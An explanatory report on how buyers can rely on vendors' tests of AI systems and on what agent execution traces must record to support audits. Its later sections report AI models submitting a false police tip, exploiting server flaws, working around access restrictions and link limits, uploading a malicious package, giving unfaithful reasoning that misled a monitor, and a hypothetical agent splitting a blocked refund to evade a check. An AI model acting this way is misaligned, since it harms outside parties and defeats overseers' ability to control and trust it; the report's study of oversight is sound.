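Banks buy many statistical models, such as credit scores and fraud detectors, and their regulators have long advised them on doing so. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2).

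The new guidance assumes that similar models can present different risks at different banks. It treats validation of vendor products, by the bank or an outside party, as an important part of managing that risk. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's design, development data and performance, then regularly comparing its outputs with actual outcomes to check that it is accurate and still fit for its purpose. A bank that customises the model should document and justify the changes. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may keep code, data and methods secret, but says the same principles still apply.

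The 2011 text was more demanding about relying on a vendor's tests: "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products." Banks were to obtain information about the data behind a vendor's model and assess how well those data represented their own situation. They were also to require the vendor's test results and a clear statement of the model's limits and of where its use might be problematic. Once the model was in use, they were to monitor it against their own outcomes.

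The new vendor section is much shorter. It still covers understanding the development data, but it no longer explicitly mentions comparing that data with the bank's own situation. It's hard to judge whether a model is fit for purpose without this comparison, so a careful bank will make it anyway, but a bank that wants to do the minimum can now more easily justify leaving it out.

Failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

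The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and changing quickly. It gives banks a page of advice on checking a fraud score they buy, but for an agent that refunds disputed card payments, it has only a footnote leaving the decision to the bank's own risk management. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents. It's reasonable not to write detailed rules for a technology that may look different in a year. But the advice to compare a product's outputs with real outcomes hardly depends on the technology, and it matters at least as much for agents as for credit scores.

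### The purpose the vendor had in mind

The EU's AI Act ties the vendor's assessment to the system's intended purpose, rather than to whether the buyer's data resemble the vendor's. The intended purpose is the use the vendor designed the system for, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the vendor's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Although a US employer can't rely on a sales brochure as evidence that a test works, a European buyer can use one against the vendor as evidence of what the vendor said the system was for.

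The detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to hire people, evaluate workers and score credit. The vendor must test such a system against measures suited to its intended purpose and report its accuracy in the instructions. The system's data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. For most high-risk uses, including employment, the vendor carries out the required assessment itself, without an outside body. The buyer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls.

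Article 25 deals with a buyer that departs from this arrangement. The buyer becomes the provider, with the vendor's legal duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market (a contract can share out the duties differently)
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system stays high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

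Changing the refund agent's purpose could make it a high-risk system, because handling refunds isn't on the high-risk list but evaluating workers is. Suppose the retailer notices that the agent is good at judging disputes, and uses it to score how well the human clerks handle theirs. The model, the order database and the disputes are the same as before, but once the high-risk rules apply, the retailer is the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it for the new use. The vendor's 10,000 refund cases will be little help in that assessment, since they contain no ratings of clerks.

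The original vendor normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. The retailer could then have a provider's duties without the documents that would help it meet them.

A "substantial" modification is one that the vendor didn't foresee or plan for in its first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. This gives vendors a reason to plan for customisation. A vendor of hiring software could test a range of settings and include them in its assessment. Customers could then adjust the software within that range without taking on the vendor's duties.

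Intended purpose is a weak guide for buyers because it can be very broad. "Handling refund requests for online shops" covers both a kettle shop with simple terms and a laptop shop where 30% of requests are disputes. Both use the product as intended, so neither triggers Article 25, but the vendor's success rate could be more than ten percentage points too high for the laptop shop. The Act does expect vendors of high-risk systems to describe the conditions of use, and a more precise description makes the intended purpose more useful to a buyer.

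### Findings from an independent verifier

The party with the test results often has something to sell, and all these rules have to deal with that. As a partial remedy, US states have started to set up independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws so far. California passed a scheme in September 2026 to designate such organisations, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five. Illinois requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have yearly outside audits from 2028, focused mainly on catastrophic risk.

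An independent verifier has less reason to flatter the product, but that does nothing to make its test more like the buyer's shop. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that a finding shouldn't carry over automatically when the system moves to another organisation or legal system, serves different people, becomes part of a different work process or informs a different kind of important decision. Nor should it attach to a developer, a brand or a family of models in general. They want each finding to come with a record of its limits, including:

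- the version, components and connected systems
- the permitted and excluded uses
- the users, the people affected and the decisions left to humans
- the data and outside tools that influence the results
- the safeguards that the finding covers
- whatever the verifier left out, and how that limits the conclusion

If the vendor changes the model or other parts of the system, someone has to review the finding again.

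The argument rests on the fact that a system's performance and risks can change with its configuration and use. The evidence from different harnesses and hospitals supports that, but Kalkar and colleagues don't measure how often a finding fails in a new setting. They also belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field that would have much more work if every new setting needed a new evaluation. Applied strictly, the proposal would require a separate study for every workplace, as the old view of employment tests did, and small shops couldn't afford that.

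The word "automatically" allows for exceptions. A verifier could explain why a finding should hold in a second organization, much as an employer uses two job analyses to justify relying on another party's study. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that many uses need no outside verifier, and that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough. In their example, the same model might need independent verification when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

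Access is a harder problem because a verifier needs information from both the developer, which knows how the model was built, and the buyer, which knows how its staff use it. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside developer for data about its own automated system and couldn't supply those data completely or on time when state auditors asked for them. They propose letting verifiers report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information.

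### How similar is similar enough

The rules disagree about what has to match before a buyer can rely on someone else's result:

| Rule or proposal | What has to match | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | The main work behaviours, with no other difference likely to affect validity much | The employer runs its own study or justifies the test another way |
| New York City rules (2023) | The tool, plus some of the employer's own data once it has used the tool | The employer needs an audit that includes its data |
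| US bank guidance (2011) | The vendor's data and the bank's own situation | The bank takes the gap into account in its validation |
| US bank guidance (2026) | The model and the bank's purpose, with no set method for comparing them | The bank considers adjusting the model or its output |
| EU AI Act | The intended purpose and conditions of use | The buyer may become the provider |
| Kalkar and colleagues (2026) | Everything that the verification record lists | Someone reviews the finding for the new setting |

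None of these rules gives a number for how much the test conditions may differ from the buyer's own, and it's hard to see how they could, because the effect of a difference depends on the task. An order database that updates late matters a lot for returns but not at all for parcels that never arrived.

The retailer with many disputes should expect a success rate about 13 points below the vendor's because its mix of requests is different. Under a standard like New York's, it could still rely on the vendor's result on its first day, since it has never used the agent. A requirement to use the agent for its intended purpose wouldn't prevent this either, because the retailer is using it for refunds, as intended.

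The main test in the Uniform Guidelines might not help, since the work at both shops consists of reading a request, looking up an order and applying a policy. The retailer would have to notice that the mix of requests is another difference likely to affect the result. Comparing the vendor's data with its own, as the 2011 bank guidance advises, would have led the retailer straight to the problem. So would the new review that Kalkar and colleagues insist on for a new customer base.

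None of these rules requires the retailer to make that comparison for its refund agent, because the agent isn't used to choose staff, isn't used by a bank and isn't on the EU's high-risk list. A clerk could count a few hundred past requests by type in perhaps a day, which would reveal most of the 13-point gap before the agent paid its first refund.

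## What an execution trace contains and when it is complete

Suppose the retailer requires a clerk to approve any refund above £200 before it is issued. Its finance team wants to know whether anyone approved the £400 refund for the laptop that was never returned. The retailer's computers recorded a lot about that afternoon, but most of those records were made for other purposes and may not contain the answer.

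### Logs, traces, audit trails and dashboards

OpenTelemetry's *Logs*, from an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software, defines a log as a text record with a timestamp. OpenTelemetry uses "trace" for the path of one request through a system. An execution trace applies the same idea to one run of an agent. The retailer might have four kinds of record:

| Record | What it holds | A question it can answer |
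|---|---|---|
| Application log | Timestamped messages from one program | Did the payment server report an error at 14:05? |
| Execution trace | The steps of one agent run, in order | How did the agent come to pay this refund? |
| Audit trail | Traces and related records, kept and protected | Can an outsider check that this refund followed the rules? |
| Monitoring dashboard | Totals and averages across many runs | Is the agent paying more refunds than usual today? |

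The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as "a chronological record of system activities". One of its definitions of *audit trail* also requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". A file with thousands of entries in the right order is a log, but it's a poor audit trail if nobody can work out from it what happened.

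*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but leave out approvals or who made a request. Monitoring tools may also keep only a sample of traces to save space. A 10% sample is enough to estimate how long refunds usually take, but it has a 90% chance of missing the trace for the laptop.

The finance team can't rely on the agent's settings either. The settings may show that the retailer switched on an approval step, but Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a configuration only shows what an agent could do. The team needs a record of the run to find out what the agent did.

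### What to record

A full trace of a refund covers eight things. The last column of the table compares them with the list in *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a framework from India's IT ministry that uses traces to score agents' test runs.

| Field | For the laptop | On AgentAudit's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Customer account 881 | The request, but not who made it |
| Versions of the model and instructions | Release 4.2, instructions version 17 | The model, but no version of the instructions |
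| What the model was shown | The full prompt at each step | Yes |
| Tool calls, with their arguments and results | "Refund £400 on order 5120", "paid" | Yes |
| Refusals and retries | One failed look-up, then a second try | Not as a separate item |
| Approvals | Clerk 12, £400, order 5120 | No |
| Hand-offs to other agents | None | No |
| Final effect | £400 on the customer's card | Yes, as changes in the test environment |

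An argument here is a detail that the agent passes to a tool, such as the amount of a refund.

It's easy to record the customer's messages and forget the prompt. The messages alone don't show what the model received, because the software may have shortened a long conversation. AgentAudit keeps both the original request and the prompt that the model received, and compares their meaning. A large difference can reveal that an attacker added an instruction to the prompt.

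Tool results help locate a mistake. In one of Nag and colleagues' examples, a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent tells the user $1,000. The trace shows that the tool was right and the model changed the number. Someone with only the final message couldn't tell whether the tool or the model had failed.

AgentAudit can omit approvals because it runs agents in simulated environments. It also records the correct answers, which a live trace can't do because the retailer's systems have no record of whether a customer is telling the truth. A trace format that works well for a vendor's tests may therefore lack the approval field that the retailer's finance team needs.

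Standard monitoring formats have gaps too. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which are still in development, cover the agent's version, the model and a conversation identifier, where the software has them. Recording the standing instructions and the messages sent to the model is optional. No field that OpenTelemetry requires or recommends for an agent run records a person's approval, so the retailer would have to add one.

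An audit record can meet general security rules without stating the amount of a refund. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, the university's version of a common security control, requires each record to show the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved. "Refund, 14:05, payment server, refund agent, paid, account 881" meets all six requirements. Zhao and colleagues find a similar gap in a draft internet standard for managing agents' identities. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A retailer that recorded only these fields couldn't tell a £30 refund from a £400 one.

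### One refund, with and without the approval

Here is a short trace of the laptop refund, without the prompts. The request came from customer account 881, and the agent was running release 4.2 with version 17 of the shop's instructions.

| Step | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Customer asks for a refund on order 5120 | Run starts |
| 2 | 14:02:12 | Agent looks up the order | Laptop, £400, card payment |
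| 3 | 14:02:15 | Agent looks up the return | No answer from the warehouse system |
| 4 | 14:02:20 | Agent looks up the return again | "Returned on Monday" |
| 5 | 14:05:40 | Clerk 12 reviews a £400 refund on order 5120 | Approved |
| 6 | 14:05:42 | Agent refunds £400 to the original card | Paid |
| 7 | 14:05:44 | Agent writes to the customer | "Your refund is on its way" |

To check the £200 rule, the finance team needs the amount, the clerk's decision on this refund, and the times of the decision and payment. The refund was above £200 and the clerk approved it two seconds before the agent paid, so it complied with the rule. It was still a bad refund, because the laptop never came back. Step 4 shows that the agent relied on a false report from the warehouse system, so the team can investigate that system next.

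If the clerk had rejected the refund, or had approved it only at 14:20, the same trace would show a violation.

Suppose the agent's software doesn't record approvals, so step 5 is missing. The other six entries are still accurate, and they show a refund above £200 and a gap of more than three minutes before the payment. A clerk may have approved the refund in that time, or the payment system may have been slow. The team can't tell whether the refund complied with the rule, and recording more details about the look-ups wouldn't change that.

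A missing approval isn't always undecidable, though. It depends on whether the record would have contained an approval if there had been one:

| What the retailer has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An approval of this refund, dated before the payment | Complied |
| A rejection, or an approval dated after the payment | Violated |
| A complete log of all approvals, with none for this refund | Violated |
| No record of approvals at all | Undecidable |
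| A log of approvals that lost the hour in question | Undecidable |

Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Auditable Agents*, illustrate this with invented emails. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, through a server that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that the user clicked to confirm, but the server's complete log contained no permission, so the email violated the policy. For another, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor would be wrong to report a violation in this second case, because the permission might have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

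The approval record also has to identify what the clerk approved. If the trace records only that clerk 12 approved "a refund" at 14:05, and the clerk handled six refunds that minute, the finance team still can't tell whether the laptop refund was one of them.

### Why more data may not help

Nian and colleagues state the general point as their Proposition 1. A rule is decidable only if every field it needs appears in at least one of the relevant entries, however many events the software logged.

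This follows directly from the definition of a decidable rule, and Nian and colleagues admit that it isn't a deep result. It's useful because it gives a buyer a reason to check the design of the record before its size. If a vendor's software has no place to store an approval, the retailer can't check the £200 rule from its traces, even if it keeps ten million of them.

Taken literally, the proposition is a little too strict. The £200 rule needs the approval field, so it implies that a trace without that field is undecidable even for the £30 kettle, although a £30 refund doesn't need approval. The fields a rule needs can depend on what the other fields contain.

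An older method handles the kettle correctly. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) treat each fact in a log as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm first finds the cases to which a rule applies, here refunds above £200, and then checks the remaining conditions for those cases only. It returns anything it can't settle as a shorter rule to check later. If the laptop's trace lacks step 5, the remaining question is whether a clerk approved £400 on order 5120 before 14:05:42. The finance team can look for the answer in the clerk's email.

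Garg and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which a log can be incomplete. At the retailer they would look like this:

- Subjective: the policy accepts late returns "with a good excuse", and a program can't look up whether an excuse is good.
- Future: the shop has 30 days to collect a faulty fridge, and only ten have passed.
- Spatial: the clerk's approval is in another system that the finance team hasn't searched.
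- Past: the software never recorded that an event took place.

The retailer can fix spatial gaps by combining its records and future gaps by waiting. It can prevent past gaps only by recording events when they happen. A subjective condition needs a person's judgement, however good the log is. Garg and colleagues tried their method on the US health-privacy rule, which has 84 clauses about passing on medical information. They estimated that a computer could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and fewer than 80% in the other 43.

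Many refund policies also require judgment. A trace can record a customer's story about a funeral and show that the agent accepted it, but someone at the retailer still has to decide whether the story was a good enough reason for returning a coat two weeks late.

### The five parts of an audit verdict

The £200 rule is only part of what an auditor would want to know about the laptop. Nian and colleagues write a full verdict as *V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)*, where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* whether it complied, *r* who was responsible and *σ* how well protected the evidence is. Each part depends on a different quality of the record, which they call a dimension of auditability, and they propose two metrics for each:

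| Part | Dimension | Verdict on the laptop | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | Action recoverability | The agent refunded £400 on order 5120 | Share of relevant actions recorded; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| *c* | Lifecycle coverage | It paid after a failed look-up, a retry and a clerk's review | Share of the run's phases recorded; number of steps or amount of time in the missing phases |
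| *ν* | Policy checkability | The refund complied with the £200 rule | Share of rules that are decidable; time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| *r* | Responsibility attribution | Customer 881 asked, clerk 12 approved, release 4.2 paid | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| *σ* | Evidence integrity | The log carries a digital signature | Strength of protection, from 0 (none) to 3 (signed); time needed to verify it |

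The two metrics for actions measure different failures. If a log contains only "refund tool ran" for each refund, it records every refund, but nobody can reconstruct any of them from it.

A trace needs context because a sequence of actions can break a rule that each action obeys on its own. Suppose the payment tool refuses a £400 refund for lack of approval, and the agent then pays £200 twice. Neither payment is above £200, so a list of successful payments looks fine. The retailer can detect this only if the trace includes the refusal and links both payments to the same request. Nian and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that sends an email after a policy check has blocked an earlier version. If the trace omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the email was normal or an attempt to get round the check.

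Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents pass work to each other. In another of the paper's examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party component to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request but not that A started the task or that the system chose the component at runtime. An investigator who saw only that log would probably blame B.

Evidence integrity supports the other four, since none of them is worth much if someone could have edited the record unnoticed. The levels of protection, from weakest to strongest, are none, a log that only allows additions, a log that links its entries so that a change to one shows up in the next, and a signature.

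Nian and colleagues argue that these five dimensions are enough because each part of the verdict needs exactly one. That's a sensible way to organise an audit, but the number of dimensions depends on how they chose to write the verdict, and they acknowledge they have no formal proof. A retailer that also wanted its verdicts to cover the harm done would need to record what each refund cost and whether it got the money back.

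### What the scores miss

The laptop trace also shows why a good score on these metrics can be misleading. Count the six steps after the customer's request as relevant actions, and divide the run into five phases: request, look-up, approval, payment and reply. Suppose the retailer has four rules:

- A clerk must approve refunds above £200 in advance.
- The agent must not refund more than the customer paid.
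- The warehouse must report a return before the agent pays.
- The money must go back to the original card.

Leaving out the clerk's approval or the message to the customer has almost the same effect on the scores:

| | Approval missing | Message missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant actions recorded | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Phases recorded | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Steps in the missing phase | 1 | 1 |
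| Rules that are decidable | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if seven of their metrics meet thresholds that each organisation sets. Six of the thresholds are minimums, and the seventh is a maximum for the steps or time in missing phases. They don't suggest values for any of them. A retailer that required 80% of actions and 80% of phases would accept both traces on those two metrics. The problem shows up only in the share of decidable rules, which weights every rule equally. If the retailer had 40 rules, mostly about wording and tone, being unable to decide the £200 rule would lower that share by just 2.5 percentage points.

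The scores also need a count that the trace can't supply. To know that the software recorded five actions out of six, someone has to know that there were six. For refunds, the card company can provide that count. If it reports 1,000 refunds for last month and the retailer has 980 traces, then 20 refunds have no trace.

Whether those 20 matter depends on what the retailer wants to claim. As Zhao and colleagues explain, one properly documented violation is enough to disprove a statement such as "a clerk approved every refund above £200 in March", even if other records are missing. To support the statement, the retailer needs evidence on every refund it covers. If the card company's list shows that all 20 were below £200, their missing traces don't affect the claim.

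### Could the retailer just record everything?

*Auditable Agents* is about deciding which fields a set of rules requires. Some engineers would skip this step and record as much as possible. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, calls for recording every action "with full provenance", including why the agent decided to act.

There's a good argument for recording more than the £200 rule requires, because the retailer can't predict every question it will have. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no other trace. If a customer complains next year that the agent treated people with foreign names differently, the retailer could use the extra records to investigate.

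But a record of "everything" contains only what someone thought to include. Under the same catalogue, a trace should include tool calls with their parameters, yet its sample code writes an entry before each call with only the time, session, function name and phase. In the laptop example, that entry would show that the refund tool was about to run, but not the £400. The sample is only an illustration, and a real system would probably store more, but it shows how easily a record of every action can omit the detail that a rule needs.

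Some of the facts also lie outside the agent's software. The fullest possible trace of the laptop refund would still record that the laptop came back on Monday, because the warehouse system reported that. It wouldn't show whether the clerk looked at the order before approving it. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping for clues, but it is also model output and may not accurately explain why the agent paid.

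Recording more also takes more storage and staff time and puts more of the customers' personal information at risk. Nian and colleagues limit the record to actions that bear on a policy, such as tool calls, approvals and hand-offs, rather than including every internal state of the model.

So a trace can only be complete for a particular set of questions. A trace of each paid refund, with its approval, is complete for checking the £200 rule. But the vendor's 0.5% rate of unauthorised refunds is a share of all requests. To compare the agent with that rate, the retailer also needs traces of the refused requests, the release that handled each request, and the customer's first message, so that it can sort the requests into the vendor's three types.

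The retailer can work out most of this before the agent pays anyone. It can write down the questions that its finance team, its customers and the vendor are likely to ask, then run one test refund and try to answer them all from the trace. If it can't answer one, it still has time to add the missing field. It would be sensible to include a few fields that are easy to record but aren't needed for any question yet, such as version numbers, because nobody can add them to old traces.

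## The argument that accountability needs complete traces

However carefully the retailer lists its questions before the agent goes live, someone will later ask one that isn't on the list. It could avoid this problem by recording the whole of every run and working out afterwards which parts matter. The full argument for doing so goes like this:

1. AI agents cause effects that someone has to answer for.
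2. A fair verdict on such an effect needs the action, its context, the rule that applied and the party responsible.
3. The outcome alone doesn't settle these things.
4. Running the agent again doesn't settle them either, because it may act differently.
5. The agent's own explanation is too unreliable to fill the gap.
6. Nobody knows in advance which step of a run will matter.
7. So the organisation should record the whole run.

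Nian and colleagues make a similar argument. They hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, but they would record only the actions that bear on a policy. Most of the premises in the argument for complete traces support keeping some record made at the time. Only the claim that nobody knows which step will matter supports keeping everything, so the conclusion depends mainly on that claim.

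### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up small tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, from a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. The page didn't describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

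Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. For almost 12 weeks, they had the outcome of the run but did not know that an AI had written the tip or whose AI it was.

Anthropic's records filled in most of the rest, showing which model had acted, what its task was, what it wrote and what its instructions were. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but they didn't ban submitting forms.

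Without that detail, an investigator with only the tip and the model's name might conclude that the model had disobeyed. The instructions show that their writers left a gap and that someone had let the model act on live websites. People can still disagree about whether a false murder tip counts as "destructive", but they can now argue about the actual wording. Anthropic's records of the run couldn't show whether a detective had followed up the tip, but the police records did.

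According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local news report, Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The log had existed for 72 days before anyone noticed the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had recorded the run but hadn't reviewed it. In response, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

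Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of action. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that needed a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round limits in its page-fetching tool. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can check that claim only when an organisation speaks up, as the Philadelphia police did.

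Incidents are hard to find among this many transcripts. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August these turned out to include a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran about 481 million transcripts through a filter for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. In September the company reported that it had found nothing else as severe. The police tip turned up later that month. Anthropic regards it as much less serious than the break-ins, so the review may have passed over it, or the scan may not have covered that test.

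A retailer has an easier job because it knows what it's looking for. If its staff check every week that the items given larger refunds are back on the shelf, they will notice the missing laptop within days instead of a month.

### Running it again, or asking it why

The hacking exercises also provide good evidence about reruns and explanations. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

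In one incident, an unreleased research model broke into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. An investigator who had only the replays would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the model had carried on attacking, while reading only the transcript would have made it seem more careful than it was. Investigators need the record to judge what an agent did, though reruns are more useful for estimating what it might do next time.

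Anthropic could restart the model halfway through for the replays only because it had saved what the model had seen up to that point. The replays still weren't exact, because another Claude model had to simulate the tool results that followed.

The evidence about explanations comes from Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted this and said that the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In September it regretted having made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Two of its experiments show why:

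- Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. They judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions.
- Anthropic edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

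If the stated belief had been driving the model's actions, changing the belief should have changed them. Only a much blunter edit, a line stating that the server was on the public internet, stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. The model's answers also varied with their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers that Anthropic described as private notes.

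Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar gap in 2025 with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time, though both models are now old.

A model's reasoning still has some value. Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The break-ins involved one company's models in hacking exercises, without the usual safeguards. An agent that misread a return date may well describe its mistake correctly.

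Still, the retailer shouldn't settle a dispute on the model's reasoning alone. Asking the agent a month later why it paid for the laptop is even less useful, because the model normally has no memory of that afternoon and its answer is a guess based on whatever records the retailer puts in the prompt.

### Finding the step that mattered

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentRx* how well people and software can find the cause of a failure when they have the whole trace. They collected 170 failed runs of AI agents. Annotators marked the failures in each run and then identified the critical one, the first from which the agent never recovered.

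The critical failures were of many kinds. In 39 failed runs on τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent lacked necessary information in 13, misread a tool result in eight, and departed from its instructions or plan in another eight. The other ten had a mixture of causes. Many runs also contained more than one failure. A system that does web and file tasks had 295 failures in 44 runs.

In one of those runs, a coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps accordingly. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked it. A log of only errors and blocked actions would have made the filter look like the cause, and AgentRx's own software identified the filter as the cause even with the full trace. So nobody can choose the important steps in advance.

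But having every step doesn't mean that anyone can find the right one. AgentRx works out rules from the tool descriptions, the shop's policy (if there is one) and the run itself. It checks each step against these rules and passes a list of violations to an AI judge, which picks the critical step. Barke and colleagues compared this with a judge that had the same trace but no list:

| Failed runs | Median number of steps | Judge alone found the exact step | AgentRx found the exact step |
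|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The AgentRx figures are for its best variant on each kind of run, so they slightly overstate its performance. Even so, AgentRx missed the critical step in more than half of the retail failures. It did better at identifying the agent responsible, naming the right one 71% of the time on the web and file tasks, where several agents work together.

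These methods are improving. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, an earlier set of failed multi-agent runs, in 2025. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Barke and colleagues adapted the Who&When method to their retail runs, where it found 18.8% of the critical steps. They mainly used GPT-5 as the judge, and current models would probably do better.

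The annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs, but they took about 20 minutes to annotate each retail run. People can also disagree about what counts as the cause. In one run, the Who&When annotators blamed a step that the agent later recovered from by handing the job to another agent. Barke and colleagues blamed a later step in which the agent made up a file path. Both groups had the full trace but defined the decisive failure differently.

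Nian and colleagues point to another difficulty. A trace normally records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer that the laptop payment was based on the warehouse's report of a return. The retailer's software could record some of these links, for instance by storing each payment with the look-ups that supplied the amount and confirmed the return. That would probably help an investigator more than recording extra steps.

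### Monitoring, blocking and better models

A company that already monitors its agents still needs complete traces. A dashboard can't settle a dispute over one refund. AI monitors that read each run are a more serious alternative. When Anthropic tried out new monitors of this kind on the hacking incidents, they caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. But an alert is a reason to investigate, and the investigator then needs the trace. Companies need monitors as well as traces, since the police tip sat in a log for 72 days because no monitor could spot it.

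Other critics would rather spend the money on blocking bad actions. They have a point, since no trace could have kept the false tip off the police website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For payments that are hard to reverse, the retailer should set a firm limit in the payment tool before it works on its traces.

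But blocking can't replace the record, because a block stops only what someone thought to forbid, and nobody had forbidden the model to submit forms. Companies also need old traces to test new blocks. Anthropic checked its blocking systems against the three main hacking incidents and concluded that the one in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of them. Blocks can be wrong as well, and a customer whose legitimate refund was blocked is entitled to an explanation.

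Better-aligned models would also reduce the number of incidents. In a simulated version of one hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But a perfectly aligned model would still have refunded the laptop, because the warehouse system listed it as returned.

Keeping only a sample of the traces also gets riskier as failures become rarer. If a much better agent makes only five bad refunds a year, a random 10% sample of its traces has a 59% chance of missing all five.

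### Paying without finding fault

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was at fault. Lawmakers could apply it to whoever deploys an AI agent, and then nobody would need to study the agent's instructions to decide who pays.

This objection is the strongest one when the sums are small. A retailer can adopt much the same rule for itself by absorbing every bad refund under £50. It then needs no trace to decide who bears the loss on a £30 kettle.

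For larger harms, someone still has to connect the harm to the agent. Strict liability would not have helped the Philadelphia police in August, when they didn't know an AI company was involved. The EU's revised product-liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, doesn't require proof of fault, but an injured person normally still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, but this is of little use if the company didn't record any.

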